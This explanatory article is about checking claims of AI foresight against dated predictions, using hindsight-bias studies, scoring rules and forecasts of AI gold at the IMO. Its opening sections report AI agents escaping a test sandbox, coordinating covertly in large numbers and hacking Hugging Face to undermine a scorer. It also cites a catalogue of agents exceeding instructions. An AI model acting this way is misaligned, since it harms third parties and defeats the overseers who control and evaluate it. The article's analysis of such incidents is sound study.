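# Using recorded prior predictions to check claims that an AI behavior was foreseen

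## Claims of foresight and the reasons for checking them against written records

A recorded prior prediction is a statement about a future result that can be shown to have existed, in fixed wording, before its author knew the result. In artificial intelligence (AI), such statements come from forecasting contests, expert surveys, bets, published scenarios, guesses that researchers write down before an experiment, and the lists of risks that companies publish with their models. They are useful because, when an AI system does something striking, some people tend to say they saw it coming and others that nobody could have. Both claims are about what people believed earlier, and a text from that time is better evidence of this than memory.

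In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Without being told to by any person, agents got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here's why it matters* (2026), independent AI researcher Lawrence Chan called the event crazy but "not a surprise" and cited earlier texts in support. According to Chan, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* predicted in July 2022 that models might bypass "official channels" and seek rewards through security vulnerabilities. Chan also cited a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote that a model able to run its own code "could probably find some way to break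 out of the container running it." California's attorney general later sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

In contrast, Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, spoke of an "unforeseen eventuality" in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented to us".

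Some of this disagreement is only apparent. An "unprecedented" event is one that had not happened before, and people often predict such events. In its first account, which Scientific American quotes, Hugging Face could say without contradicting itself that the attack was unlike anything it had handled and that it matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". Torr's "unforeseen", however, does conflict with Chan's "not a surprise", at least if they mean the same event.

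Someone can warn of a kind of event years ahead and still be badly wrong about the instance that occurs. Cotra, whose 2022 warning Chan cites, took part in an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack and was surprised by the findings. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had got wrong. She had assumed, for example, that a few agents broke out separately. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work in isolation, had traded messages through an unapproved channel, and that some 700 of them had worked together on the attack. She had also assumed that the agents were trying to get the answer key, but most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could undermine it. The post mostly compares these findings with what Cotra believed when the investigation began, after OpenAI's disclosure, so it does not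 assess her 2022 warning.

### What happens to a forecast in memory

The obvious way to settle such a dispute would be to ask people what they used to think. The trouble is hindsight bias, the tendency, once an outcome is known, to overrate how likely it seemed beforehand. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, devised the experiment that showed this happening to people's memory of their own predictions. (The journal version followed in 1975.)

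Before President Nixon visited China and, a few months later, the Soviet Union, students at two Israeli universities received a list of fifteen possible outcomes for one of the trips and gave each a probability from 0 to 100 percent. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space program. After the trip, the same students unexpectedly received the list again in a different order. They had to repeat their original probabilities or, if they had forgotten them, give the ones they would have given just before the trip. They then marked which events they thought had happened. This last step mattered more than the researchers had expected, because students often disagreed with one another and with the press about what had taken place.

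A recalled number counted for the bias if it had moved toward the outcome, meaning it was higher than the original for an event the student believed had happened, or lower for one the student believed had not. It counted against the bias if it had moved the other way. A student showed the bias if more of their recalled numbers counted for it than against it.

About two-thirds of the students did. For events they believed had happened, the share was about three-quarters, and it grew with the delay between prediction and recall, from 67 percent at two weeks to 84 percent at three to six months. For events that had not happened, it was only 57 percent, too close to an even split to show much. The evidence is therefore strongest for the case that matters most here, when people look back on something that did occur and judge whether they expected it.

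Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical recalled values. For events that a student believed had happened, the line is

recalled probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability (in percentage points),

and for events believed not to have happened it is

recalled probability = 7 + 0.63 × original probability.

For an event that a student had put at 20 percent, the first line gives a recalled value of about 61 percent if the event happened, and the second line gives about 20 percent if it did not. An event the student had thought unlikely was therefore remembered, once it happened, as one they had thought more likely than not. The lines are fitted to medians, so they describe the group and can't be used to correct one person's recollection.

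It can be reasonable to think an event more likely after seeing it happen. Fischhoff and Beyth acknowledged this with the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. If four draws, with the ball put back each time, give two red and two blue, the best estimate of the chance of blue is one half. If a fifth draw gives blue, the estimate should rise. No such calculation is possible for a one-off event such as a state visit, so nobody can say how much of an upward revision is learning and how much is error. Asking students to recall their earlier estimates avoids this problem, because a recalled figure that differs from what the student wrote down is wrong whatever the right probability was.

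Having made a prediction did not protect the students from hindsight bias either. Another group, who had never filled in the first questionnaire, were asked what they would have answered. Compared with the typical forecasts of students who had answered beforehand, their reconstructions leaned toward the known outcomes about as often as the recollections of students who had made predictions. The fact that someone made predictions about AI is therefore a reason to find those predictions. People sometimes overlook this in disputes and offer having "made predictions at the time" as a reason to trust their summary of them.

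Fischhoff and Beyth thought that people misremember their predictions because they start from their present state of mind and adjust too little when trying to return to their earlier one. They also argued that this error can leave people unprepared for later events. Someone who gave an event a 30 percent chance but remembers giving it 50 percent may resolve to be ready next time for anything with an even chance, and will then be surprised by the next event that looks 30 percent likely. Had they remembered the correct figure, they would have learned that the available information was poor and that they should expect more surprises.

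### How large the bias is

Later studies confirmed the effect but suggested it was modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17, which they called small. The size of the effect varied with familiarity with the task, and almanac-style factual questions could produce unusually large effects. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average of 0.39 standard deviations, excluding missing effect sizes. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.39 standard deviations places the average person who knows the outcome above roughly 65 percent of those who don't.

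People also make this memory error about their own performance. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their later performance than it had been, by 0.36 standard deviations. Training meant to improve their judgment of their own abilities did not significantly change the bias.

We can't tell from the claim alone whether someone foresaw something, because a sincere person with a distorted memory will say the same thing as a sincere person with an accurate one. An average of this size still doesn't justify dismissing a particular person's claim, since many people remember correctly and some did see it coming.

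The claim that "nobody could have known" is no more reliable than a claim of foresight. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports an experiment in which participants showed one part of hindsight bias but the reverse of two others. After learning the outcome, they recalled their expectations as about 7 points closer to it than they had been. But they also rated the outcome as about 13 points less foreseeable than they had before learning it, and as less inevitable. A person can therefore overstate how much they expected an outcome and, at the same time, understate how foreseeable it was.

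*Hindsight bias*, an essay on reasoning, recommends writing predictions down in advance as a remedy. It quotes a later argument of Fischhoff's that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them are testing their own theories very weakly and will find little reason to change them.

### What "foreseen" can mean

A written record settles what someone said. It doesn't settle whether that amounts to foresight, because people use the word for at least four things:

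- Someone named the event as possible. A sentence that describes it is enough, with no indication of how likely it is.
- Someone gave it a probability. The number may be tiny. A forecaster who put an escape from a test environment at 2 percent had it in view and should still have been surprised.
- Someone expected it, in the sense of thinking it more likely than not within some stated period.
- Someone acted on it, by adding a safeguard, say, or delaying a test.

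Taking precautions doesn't prove that someone expected a problem, since people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Many people also expect a problem and do nothing about it. After the July incident, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. That admission is about the response and doesn't establish what anyone had expected.

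It also matters who made the prediction. An essay by one researcher shows what that researcher had in mind, but not that the developer had read it, let alone that the field agreed. The developer's own statements are stronger evidence against it, but only if they are about the behavior in question. CBS News reports that the attorney general said OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A warning that criminals will use AI to attack companies is different from a warning that a developer's own models will do so unasked during a test.

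Chan's article shows how easily a claim moves from one sense to another. It starts from Cotra's prediction that models *might* go around official channels, which is one person naming a possibility. The article uses this prediction and a book by two writers to support a claim about a whole community, that AI safety researchers "have warned about this possibility for years". The heading, that the event is "not a surprise", is a claim about expectation. Chan may well be right that many researchers expected something of the kind, but the quoted sentences contain a "might" and a "could probably", and neither comes with a date.

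Claims can also drift in the other direction. "This had never happened to us" can become "this was unprecedented", then "this was unforeseen", and then "no one could have foreseen it". Hugging Face was well placed to report its own experience, but the final claim is about everyone, so a single dated prediction is enough to refute it.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Economists and scholars of science policy distinguish between different ways of not knowing the future. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction between risk, where people can measure the chances, as with dice or an insurer's records of house fires, and uncertainty, where they can't. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, later made finer distinctions by asking separately how well people know the possible outcomes and how well they know the probabilities.

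| Condition | Possible outcomes | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known |
| Uncertainty | Known | Not known |
| Ambiguity | People disagree about how to describe or value them | Not the main difficulty |
| Ignorance | At least some are not in view at all | Not known |

Ambiguity is the least familiar of the four, and it can remain after the event. Torr said the model in the July attack "wasn't malicious" and did what its training had optimized it to do. Chan called the attack a clear case of a misaligned model acting in the real world. Cotra thought it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating on record six months earlier. All three were discussing the same events, so a prediction of "a serious misalignment incident" could be judged true or false depending on whose description one adopts.

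Records can help distinguish uncertainty from ignorance, the most important distinction in judging claims of foresight. People who say "nobody could have known" usually mean that the possibility was not on anyone's list. If a text from before the event names the behavior, its writer was not ignorant of the possibility, but may have been deeply uncertain about it, with no idea whether to say 1 percent or 60. With some further evidence, the finding that the writer was not ignorant can be extended to those who read the text. Other people may have remained ignorant.

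The lack of a written record doesn't show that a behavior was unforeseen, because people think of many things they never write down. When a forecaster does write down a number, such as "15 percent," they are reporting a degree of belief. They have no equivalent of an insurer's table to base it on, so the forecast still involves uncertainty rather than risk in Knight's sense. But the number lets others grade the forecast once the outcome is known, using scoring formulas that forecasters have developed.

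### Capability and behavior

A prediction about an AI system can concern its capability (what it will be able to do) or its behavior (what it will do). Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, considered the two separately when it asked whether people should have seen the attack coming. It concluded that the capability was broadly foreseeable. Several benchmarks (fixed sets of problems used to score and compare AI systems) had shown that the best models could find and exploit flaws in real software. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that two of these models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could reliably take over a simulated corporate network, which would take human experts several days. The benchmark scores did not predict that the models would choose to attack a real company in order to cheat on a test, which Epoch AI considered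 a separate and very important aspect of the incident.

The quotations Chan relies on differ in the same way. "Could probably find some way to break out" is about capability, while the statement that models might go around official channels to get their reward is about behavior. The second is therefore more relevant to what shocked people in July.

A model may rarely do something it is capable of doing. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. To predict its behavior, a forecaster would have needed to know both the model's capabilities and the conditions it would run under.

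There was also some earlier evidence about behavior. Chan notes that in May 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had catalogued 44 incidents in which agents knowingly overstepped their instructions. In one, an Anthropic model built a multi-step exploit to get out of a restricted environment and onto the open internet. Anyone who had read the catalogue could hardly say that such conduct was unimaginable, although a catalogue of past incidents is not a prediction.

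Written predictions about AI mostly concern capability, largely because a forecast of a benchmark score is easy to check. In forecasting contests, participants predict what score the best system will reach by a given date. Surveys and standing panels ask experts for the chance that AI will reach some milestone, or for the year in which it will. Scenarios, bets and dated statements by individuals range from exact wagers to loose warnings, and they concern behavior more often than the other forecasts do. Some researchers collect predictions before they report an experiment or finish a training run, so a finding about behavior can be compared with what informed people expected. Developers publish model cards and system cards, which are documents released with a model that describe its uses, test results and limits. In them, developers often name possible misbehavior but usually don't say how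 likely it is.

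## How a claim is checked, step by step

The order of work matters when checking a claim of foresight, because someone who has already seen both the outcome and the old texts can usually find a reading under which they agree. A careful check goes like this:

1. Fix the claim in words, including who is supposed to have foreseen the event.
2. Fix the event and its date.
3. Find records from before the event and prove their dates.
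4. Decide what will count as a match before comparing the records with the event.
5. Collect the full set of predictions, meaning everything the person or group predicted in the period, misses included.
6. Score the predictions that come with probabilities.
7. Compare the scores with a simple baseline, such as "no change" or "the trend continues".
8. State the verdict in the sense of "foreseen" that the records support: someone named the event, gave it a probability, expected it or acted on it.

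The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a convenient example. It is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025, and several people and groups had made numerical forecasts of this in 2021 and 2022. The example is easier to check than most claims about behavior because it concerns only capability, and there is no equivalent of the IMO's marking scheme for a behavior like deception.

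### The claim and the event

Soon after the result, a post appeared titled *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*. LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Most of the older forecasts cover AI of any kind, and a gold by an LLM can't be more likely than a gold by any kind of AI. People arguing about whether anyone foresaw "this" may therefore have different events in mind. The claim to check here is that forecasters in 2022 foresaw an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the IMO by July 2025.

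The exams took place on July 15 and 16. On July 19, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level. Willison quotes the conditions in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025): two 4.5-hour sessions, no tools, no internet, and proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI had not entered the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

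Google DeepMind had, and its result is better documented. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced on July 21 that the company's model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit, scoring 35 of 42 points. IMO coordinators graded the answers by the criteria they use for students, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. The coordinators reviewed only the answers, and the evidence for how the model produced them is the company's own account.

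The answer would have been different a year earlier or later. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached only the silver standard, with 28 points. They needed two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that several AI systems got all 42 points in July 2026.

### Records and their dates

A usable record shows that the text existed before the event and has not changed since. Forecasting platforms are good sources because they log the time of each forecast, but a checker has to use that log rather than what the site displays today. The Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* opened on March 8, 2021, and one copy of it gives a median forecast of June 12, 2026. Because members keep updating their forecasts, that median is not evidence of what they thought in 2021. The copy is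 also undated, so the median is weak evidence of what they thought in any other year.

A public archive can supply the date for ordinary web pages. It stores a copy of the page with the time of capture, which shows that the text existed by then.

Version histories show changes in wording. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the creator of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* logged a title change in July 2024, from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". Someone who reads only the current title could get the deadline for earlier bets wrong by a year.

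Histories can also let outsiders redo the scoring. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of how well AI systems forecast, using only questions that have no known answer when the forecasts are submitted. *The copier line* audits the test's scores using 2,065 published forecast files and 239 saved versions of the leaderboard. For one group of human forecasters, it calculated a score of 75.58, against a published 75.6. The history also shows that the scoring metric changed over time. Such histories are most convincing when an outside party hosts them, because git, a common version-control program, lets authors set the dates of their own entries.

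A forecaster who wants to keep a prediction private for now can publish a hash of it, which is a short string that a program computes from the text. Changing even one letter of the text changes the string, and nobody can practically work backward from the string to the text. When the forecaster later reveals the text, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. A match proves the date and the wording, but not that the forecaster made only one prediction. Someone could publish hashes of twenty incompatible forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

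For the IMO, the largest dated record is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some participants were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters gave the July 2025 outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and the domain experts gave it 8.6 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

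A smaller and more detailed record comes from November 2021, when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). People usually report their forecasts as "Christiano below 8 percent, Yudkowsky above 16". *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) quotes the original, looser wording. Christiano had written "Maybe I'll go 8%", and Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" and that more thought might change the number. Christiano turned these into "<8%" and ">16%", invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure if he wanted more credit for a win, and eventually treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 percent.

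### Deciding what counts as a match

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether it is settled and with what answer. Small differences in these rules can reverse the answer. The Manifold market on the Christiano and Yudkowsky exchange required an AI built before the olympiad, and it resolved to yes after Christiano confirmed the result. Another market about the same exam, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), required that some people outside the developer be able to run the model, and it resolved to no. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the rules for *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* named two websites as the source for the answer, and buyers paid 99.9 cents for a "no" share that could pay at most a dollar. The Metaculus question requires an open-source AI, and neither company's model was open source.

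Loosely speaking, all four groups of traders and forecasters were predicting "AI gold at the IMO". Someone who wanted to show that the crowd had been right, or that it had been wrong, could pick the market that supported that conclusion.

Traders on the Christiano and Yudkowsky market ran into this problem before the outcome was known. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano had defined the bet as requiring an AI built before the contest. In early 2025 one trader argued that a new model's gold-medal score on the 2024 problems should count if the model had never seen them. Another replied that the model would have to predate the exam. Christiano then wrote that he would judge by the 2025 IMO alone. He said this before that exam took place, so nobody could accuse him of choosing the reading to suit the result.

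Christiano had also written down in 2022 how a gold would affect his views. He said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI capability, from 30 to 50 percent. He also listed questions it would hardly bear on, including whether extrapolating trends is a good way to forecast. Recording this in advance is useful because people can reinterpret an outcome afterward as easily as a forecast.

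Deciding whether a behavior matches a prediction takes more judgment. For example, Cotra's 2022 warning was about models seeking reward, and it is arguable whether agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked were doing that. A checker should use the warning's text to decide what counts as seeking reward before looking at what the agents did.

### The scoring formulas

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability against the outcome. The most common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

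Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability of the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Over many questions, people use the average. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, for instance, used it to compare language models with people on 464 questions. An older version of the formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so it's worth checking which version a source uses.

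The logarithmic score looks only at q, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = log₂(q)

surprise in bits = −log₂(q)

If a forecaster gave an event a probability of 1/2 and it happened, the surprise is one bit. At 1/4 it is two bits, and each further bit means the probability was half as large.

Both rules are proper, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone believes the chance is b and reports p, their expected Brier score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − b), so the score is lowest when p equals b. The plain distance between forecast and outcome isn't a proper rule, because someone who believed the chance was 30 percent would get the best expected score by reporting zero.

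The two scores differ greatly in how they penalize confident mistakes. If one forecaster gave an event a 1 percent chance, another gave it 0.01 percent, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores, which measure surprise, are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. The logarithmic score is therefore more informative about striking events, which are the ones people argue about. However, a single forecast of zero for something that happens gives infinite surprise, which makes the total score infinite no matter how good the other forecasts were.

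To compare two forecasters, A and B, on the same event, one divides their probabilities:

Bayes factor = (A's probability of what happened) / (B's probability of what happened)

The new odds that A rather than B had the right probability are the earlier odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. The base-2 logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between the two surprises.

Some forecasts are spread over many possible values, such as benchmark scores or years. For these the usual measure is the percentile of the outcome, the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below the value that occurred:

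percentile of the outcome = 100 × P(X < x),

where X is the uncertain quantity and x is the value it took. Values near 0 or 100 mean surprise. Over many questions, a forecaster with well-judged uncertainty should see outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 100, so a value of 2 is nothing remarkable if it turns up once in fifty questions.

### The scores for the IMO forecasts

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Surprise (bits) | Brier score |
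|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 0.95 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 | 0.71 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The Bayes factor for the experts over the superforecasters is 0.086/0.023, or about 3.7, and for Yudkowsky over Christiano it is 2. The tournament and the exchange had different rules and dates, so comparisons between them are rougher than those within either one.

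Tournament participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so the outcome's percentile can also be calculated. If the superforecasters' 2.3 percent covers every year up to 2025, the result fell in the earliest 2 or 3 percent of their distribution.

Neither group foresaw the result in the sense of expecting it. The superforecasters gave it about a 1-in-43 chance and the experts about a 1-in-12 chance, and someone who put 50 percent on everything would have scored better than both. But both groups had assigned it a probability, so in Stirling's terms they were uncertain, not ignorant.

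Someone who began with even odds between the two groups' forecasts would end up favoring the experts' forecast by 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79 percent. This compares only two forecasts on one question, and there are several reasons not to conclude from it that the experts forecast better in general.

If gold had not come, the odds would have shifted toward the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.977/0.914, about 1.07. A typical question therefore moves the odds very little. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take, on average, about 57 questions with the same two probabilities if the experts' number is right, and about 86 if the superforecasters' is. These figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI aren't, because faster progress than expected affects many of them in the same way. On the 38 tournament questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, including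 ones on climate technology and weapons, the two groups had nearly identical accuracy.

Luck in the choice of problems also matters, because the exam has only six and a contestant can reach gold by solving five. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (August 2025) argues that the 2025 exam had one exceptionally hard problem and otherwise only easy and medium ones, so solving the rest was mostly a gain in reliability. If the hard problem had been slightly easier and two of the others harder, the same models might have missed gold.

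Christiano and a reader of his post had a similar argument in 2022. Christiano had written that winning their bet should earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", and that someone who had trusted the two men equally should then give Yudkowsky twice the weight. The reader replied that this was far too strong and suggested a factor more like 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the sentence to a footnote. He explained that the bet was imperfect evidence about whose picture of AI was right, because he and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for only a few hours.

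### Simple baselines

A baseline is a forecast that takes no insight to make, so a forecaster who can't beat it hasn't shown any, however good the score looks. The simplest baseline is "no change", which here means that no AI will win IMO gold, because none had by 2022. If a win is given a probability of 1 percent, since zero would make the surprise infinite, the baseline's surprise is 6.6 bits. Both tournament groups did better than that on this question. Across all the questions, however, individual forecasters failed to beat "no change" or a simple extrapolation of the trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that didn't happen.

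"The trend continues" is harder to apply to IMO gold, because Christiano wrote in 2022 that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The July 2025 post that calls the gold predictable uses a trend measured later, in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, counted in human working time. METR had estimated that OpenAI's o3 model could complete 20-minute tasks with 80 percent success. The post adds nine months of progress, three for the time since o3's release and six for the lag between a lab's internal and public models. It assumes that task length doubles every three months, so 20 minutes becomes 160 after nine months. IMO contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so gold looks within reach.

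The result depends heavily on choices the writer made after seeing the outcome. With a doubling time of four months, the same calculation gives 95 minutes, which is barely enough. Without the six-month lag, it gives 40 minutes, which would suggest that gold was unlikely. A reply to the post said that the phrase "was predictable" raised the suspicion of after-the-fact adjustment. The writer may have chosen every number in good faith, but a reader can't tell. This doubt wouldn't arise if someone had published the same calculation in June 2025.

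### Counting the misses

The step that people skip most often is collecting the full set of predictions. Suppose that 1,000 people each make a statement that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of naming the right date for some event. If the statements are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 percent. With 3,000 such statements it is 95 percent. After a famous event, then, somebody is likely to be able to produce an old post with the right date, even if no one had any ability to predict it. If one person had made a single statement and it came true, chance would be a poor explanation. The text of the post is the same in both cases, and only the number of other posts shows which case it is. People also copy each other's predictions. That lowers the chance that anyone is right, but when a copied guess does come true there are suddenly many matching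 posts, which looks like a consensus.

The same applies to one person with many predictions. In the Christiano and Yudkowsky exchange, a gold counted one bit in Yudkowsky's favor (0.16/0.08 is 2), and no gold would have counted about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's (0.92/0.84 is about 1.1). A person who keeps giving 16 percent to things that others put at 8 percent will therefore look impressive now and then and lose a little each time in between. It takes about eight of these losses, which people don't write posts about, to cancel one hit.

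Christiano also recorded a second forecast on the same exam. He gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, with a rule for choosing the problem in advance. In 2025 the rule selected problem 6, which none of the gold-level models solved. This forecast scored well, with a surprise of only 0.06 bits. Reporting only the 8 percent forecast would make Christiano look more generally mistaken about AI and olympiad mathematics than he was.

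*2025 in AI predictions*, which continues a yearly exercise of grading predictions from earlier years, found that most of the predictions it evaluated about 2025 overestimated how far AI would advance. The gold medal alone would suggest the opposite, that predictions about AI tend to be too cautious. The paper's author points out a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. The tournament is less open to this effect because its participants all answered questions that someone else had set.

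### Auditing failed warnings

A fair record also includes false alarms, which are predicted events or harms that did not occur even though nobody did anything to prevent them. A warning that led people to fix the problem also ends with no harm, but it doesn't count as a false alarm.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review by Hansen and Tickner that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, is a precedent for this kind of audit outside AI. It examined cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a danger that wasn't real. Hansen and Tickner first set a definition. A case qualified only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose it. They then collected 88 alleged cases from the literature and interviews. For each one, they looked at reviews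 by international scientific bodies, then national reviews if there were no international ones, and then journal articles.

Only four of the 88 met the definition:

- the US decision to plant extra corn in 1971, for fear that a crop disease would return
- the 1977 requirement for US warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- the 1976 US program of vaccination against swine flu
- US reluctance to allow the irradiation of food

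About a third of the alleged cases turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which had damaged some high-elevation forests. The science was still unsettled in another third. Most of the others were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks.

The swine flu case also shows how to tell a false alarm from a successful precaution. After an outbreak at an army base, President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. Only 40 million of about 200 million Americans got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine can hardly be the reason, since four-fifths of the population was unprotected.

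Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced, but their count can't support that conclusion. Critics of regulation had picked the 88 cases, so 4 out of 88 is not the error rate of regulation, let alone of warnings. Their definition of a false positive also leaves out alarms that regulators ignored. Large studies found no link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, but the claim that the vaccine causes autism is not a false positive in their count because no authority stopped the vaccinations. A measure of how reliable people who raise alarms are would have to include it. The cases they classed as unsettled don't show that the warnings were right either.

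The method does carry over to AI. The reviewers wrote the definition before sorting the cases, looked at every case on the list, and kept a category for "not yet known". A list of failed AI warnings would need the same treatment, because a warning without a date can stay "not yet known" forever.

### The verdict and its limits

The records support a mixed verdict on the claim about 2022. Both tournament groups gave the event a probability, but neither expected it. Some members may have given gold a much higher chance than their group did.

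The claim that *someone* expected it is different, and there is some evidence for it. In the comments on Christiano's 2022 post, one reader gave 30 percent and explained it as "just an intuition". Another had bet the new Manifold market on the question down from 58 to 40 percent, so the probability of gold on a public market was briefly above even odds. But the market used play money, and a probability that a single bettor can move by 18 points doesn't show that many people had thought hard about the question.

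A search of public records will also miss private predictions. Axios reports that OpenAI decided to try its model on the 2025 problems after seeing how it did on related tasks, so some of its staff must have had better evidence than any outside forecaster. A company has commercial reasons not to publish what its staff expect. But employees who later say they expected the result can't prove it unless they kept a dated note, message or hash that others can examine.

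The remaining difficulty is vague wording, which care in the later steps can't fix. "AI will soon do remarkable things in mathematics" fits the silver medal of 2024, the gold of 2025 and the perfect scores of 2026 equally well, and it would have fitted a lesser result too. Cotra's warning is far more specific, but nobody can score it because it has no date or probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. Questions with such short deadlines force forecasters to be specific and produce enough outcomes to distinguish skill from luck.

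## Forecasting contests on benchmark scores

In a forecasting contest, the organizers fix the questions, the deadline and the scoring formula in advance, and everyone answers the same questions. This makes it hard to report only the correct predictions, so contests provide some of the best recorded prior predictions about AI. Most of their questions are about benchmark scores, which measure capability.

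### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who works on machine learning, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years. Forecasters gave full probability distributions, so readers can check how likely they thought the actual scores were, as well as how far off they were.

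| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems in high school mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

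The record on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but it rose by 43. They predicted 52 percent for 2025, which Steinhardt found startlingly high when he first saw it. Google's Minerva model came within two points of that figure three years early.

Two of the four results, MATH and MMLU, fell outside the crowd's 90 percent intervals. If four such intervals are well calibrated and independent, two or more misses should happen only about 5 percent of the time. The MATH and MMLU scores weren't independent, since both depend on progress in large language models, so the two misses are somewhat weaker evidence against the forecasts than they would otherwise be. But the MATH result lay far out in the tail, where the forecasters had put almost no probability.

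Progress was slower than forecast only on the robustness benchmark. Steinhardt found this worrying, because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. One benchmark is weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly as the score was less than 4 points below the forecast and within the range forecasters had considered plausible.

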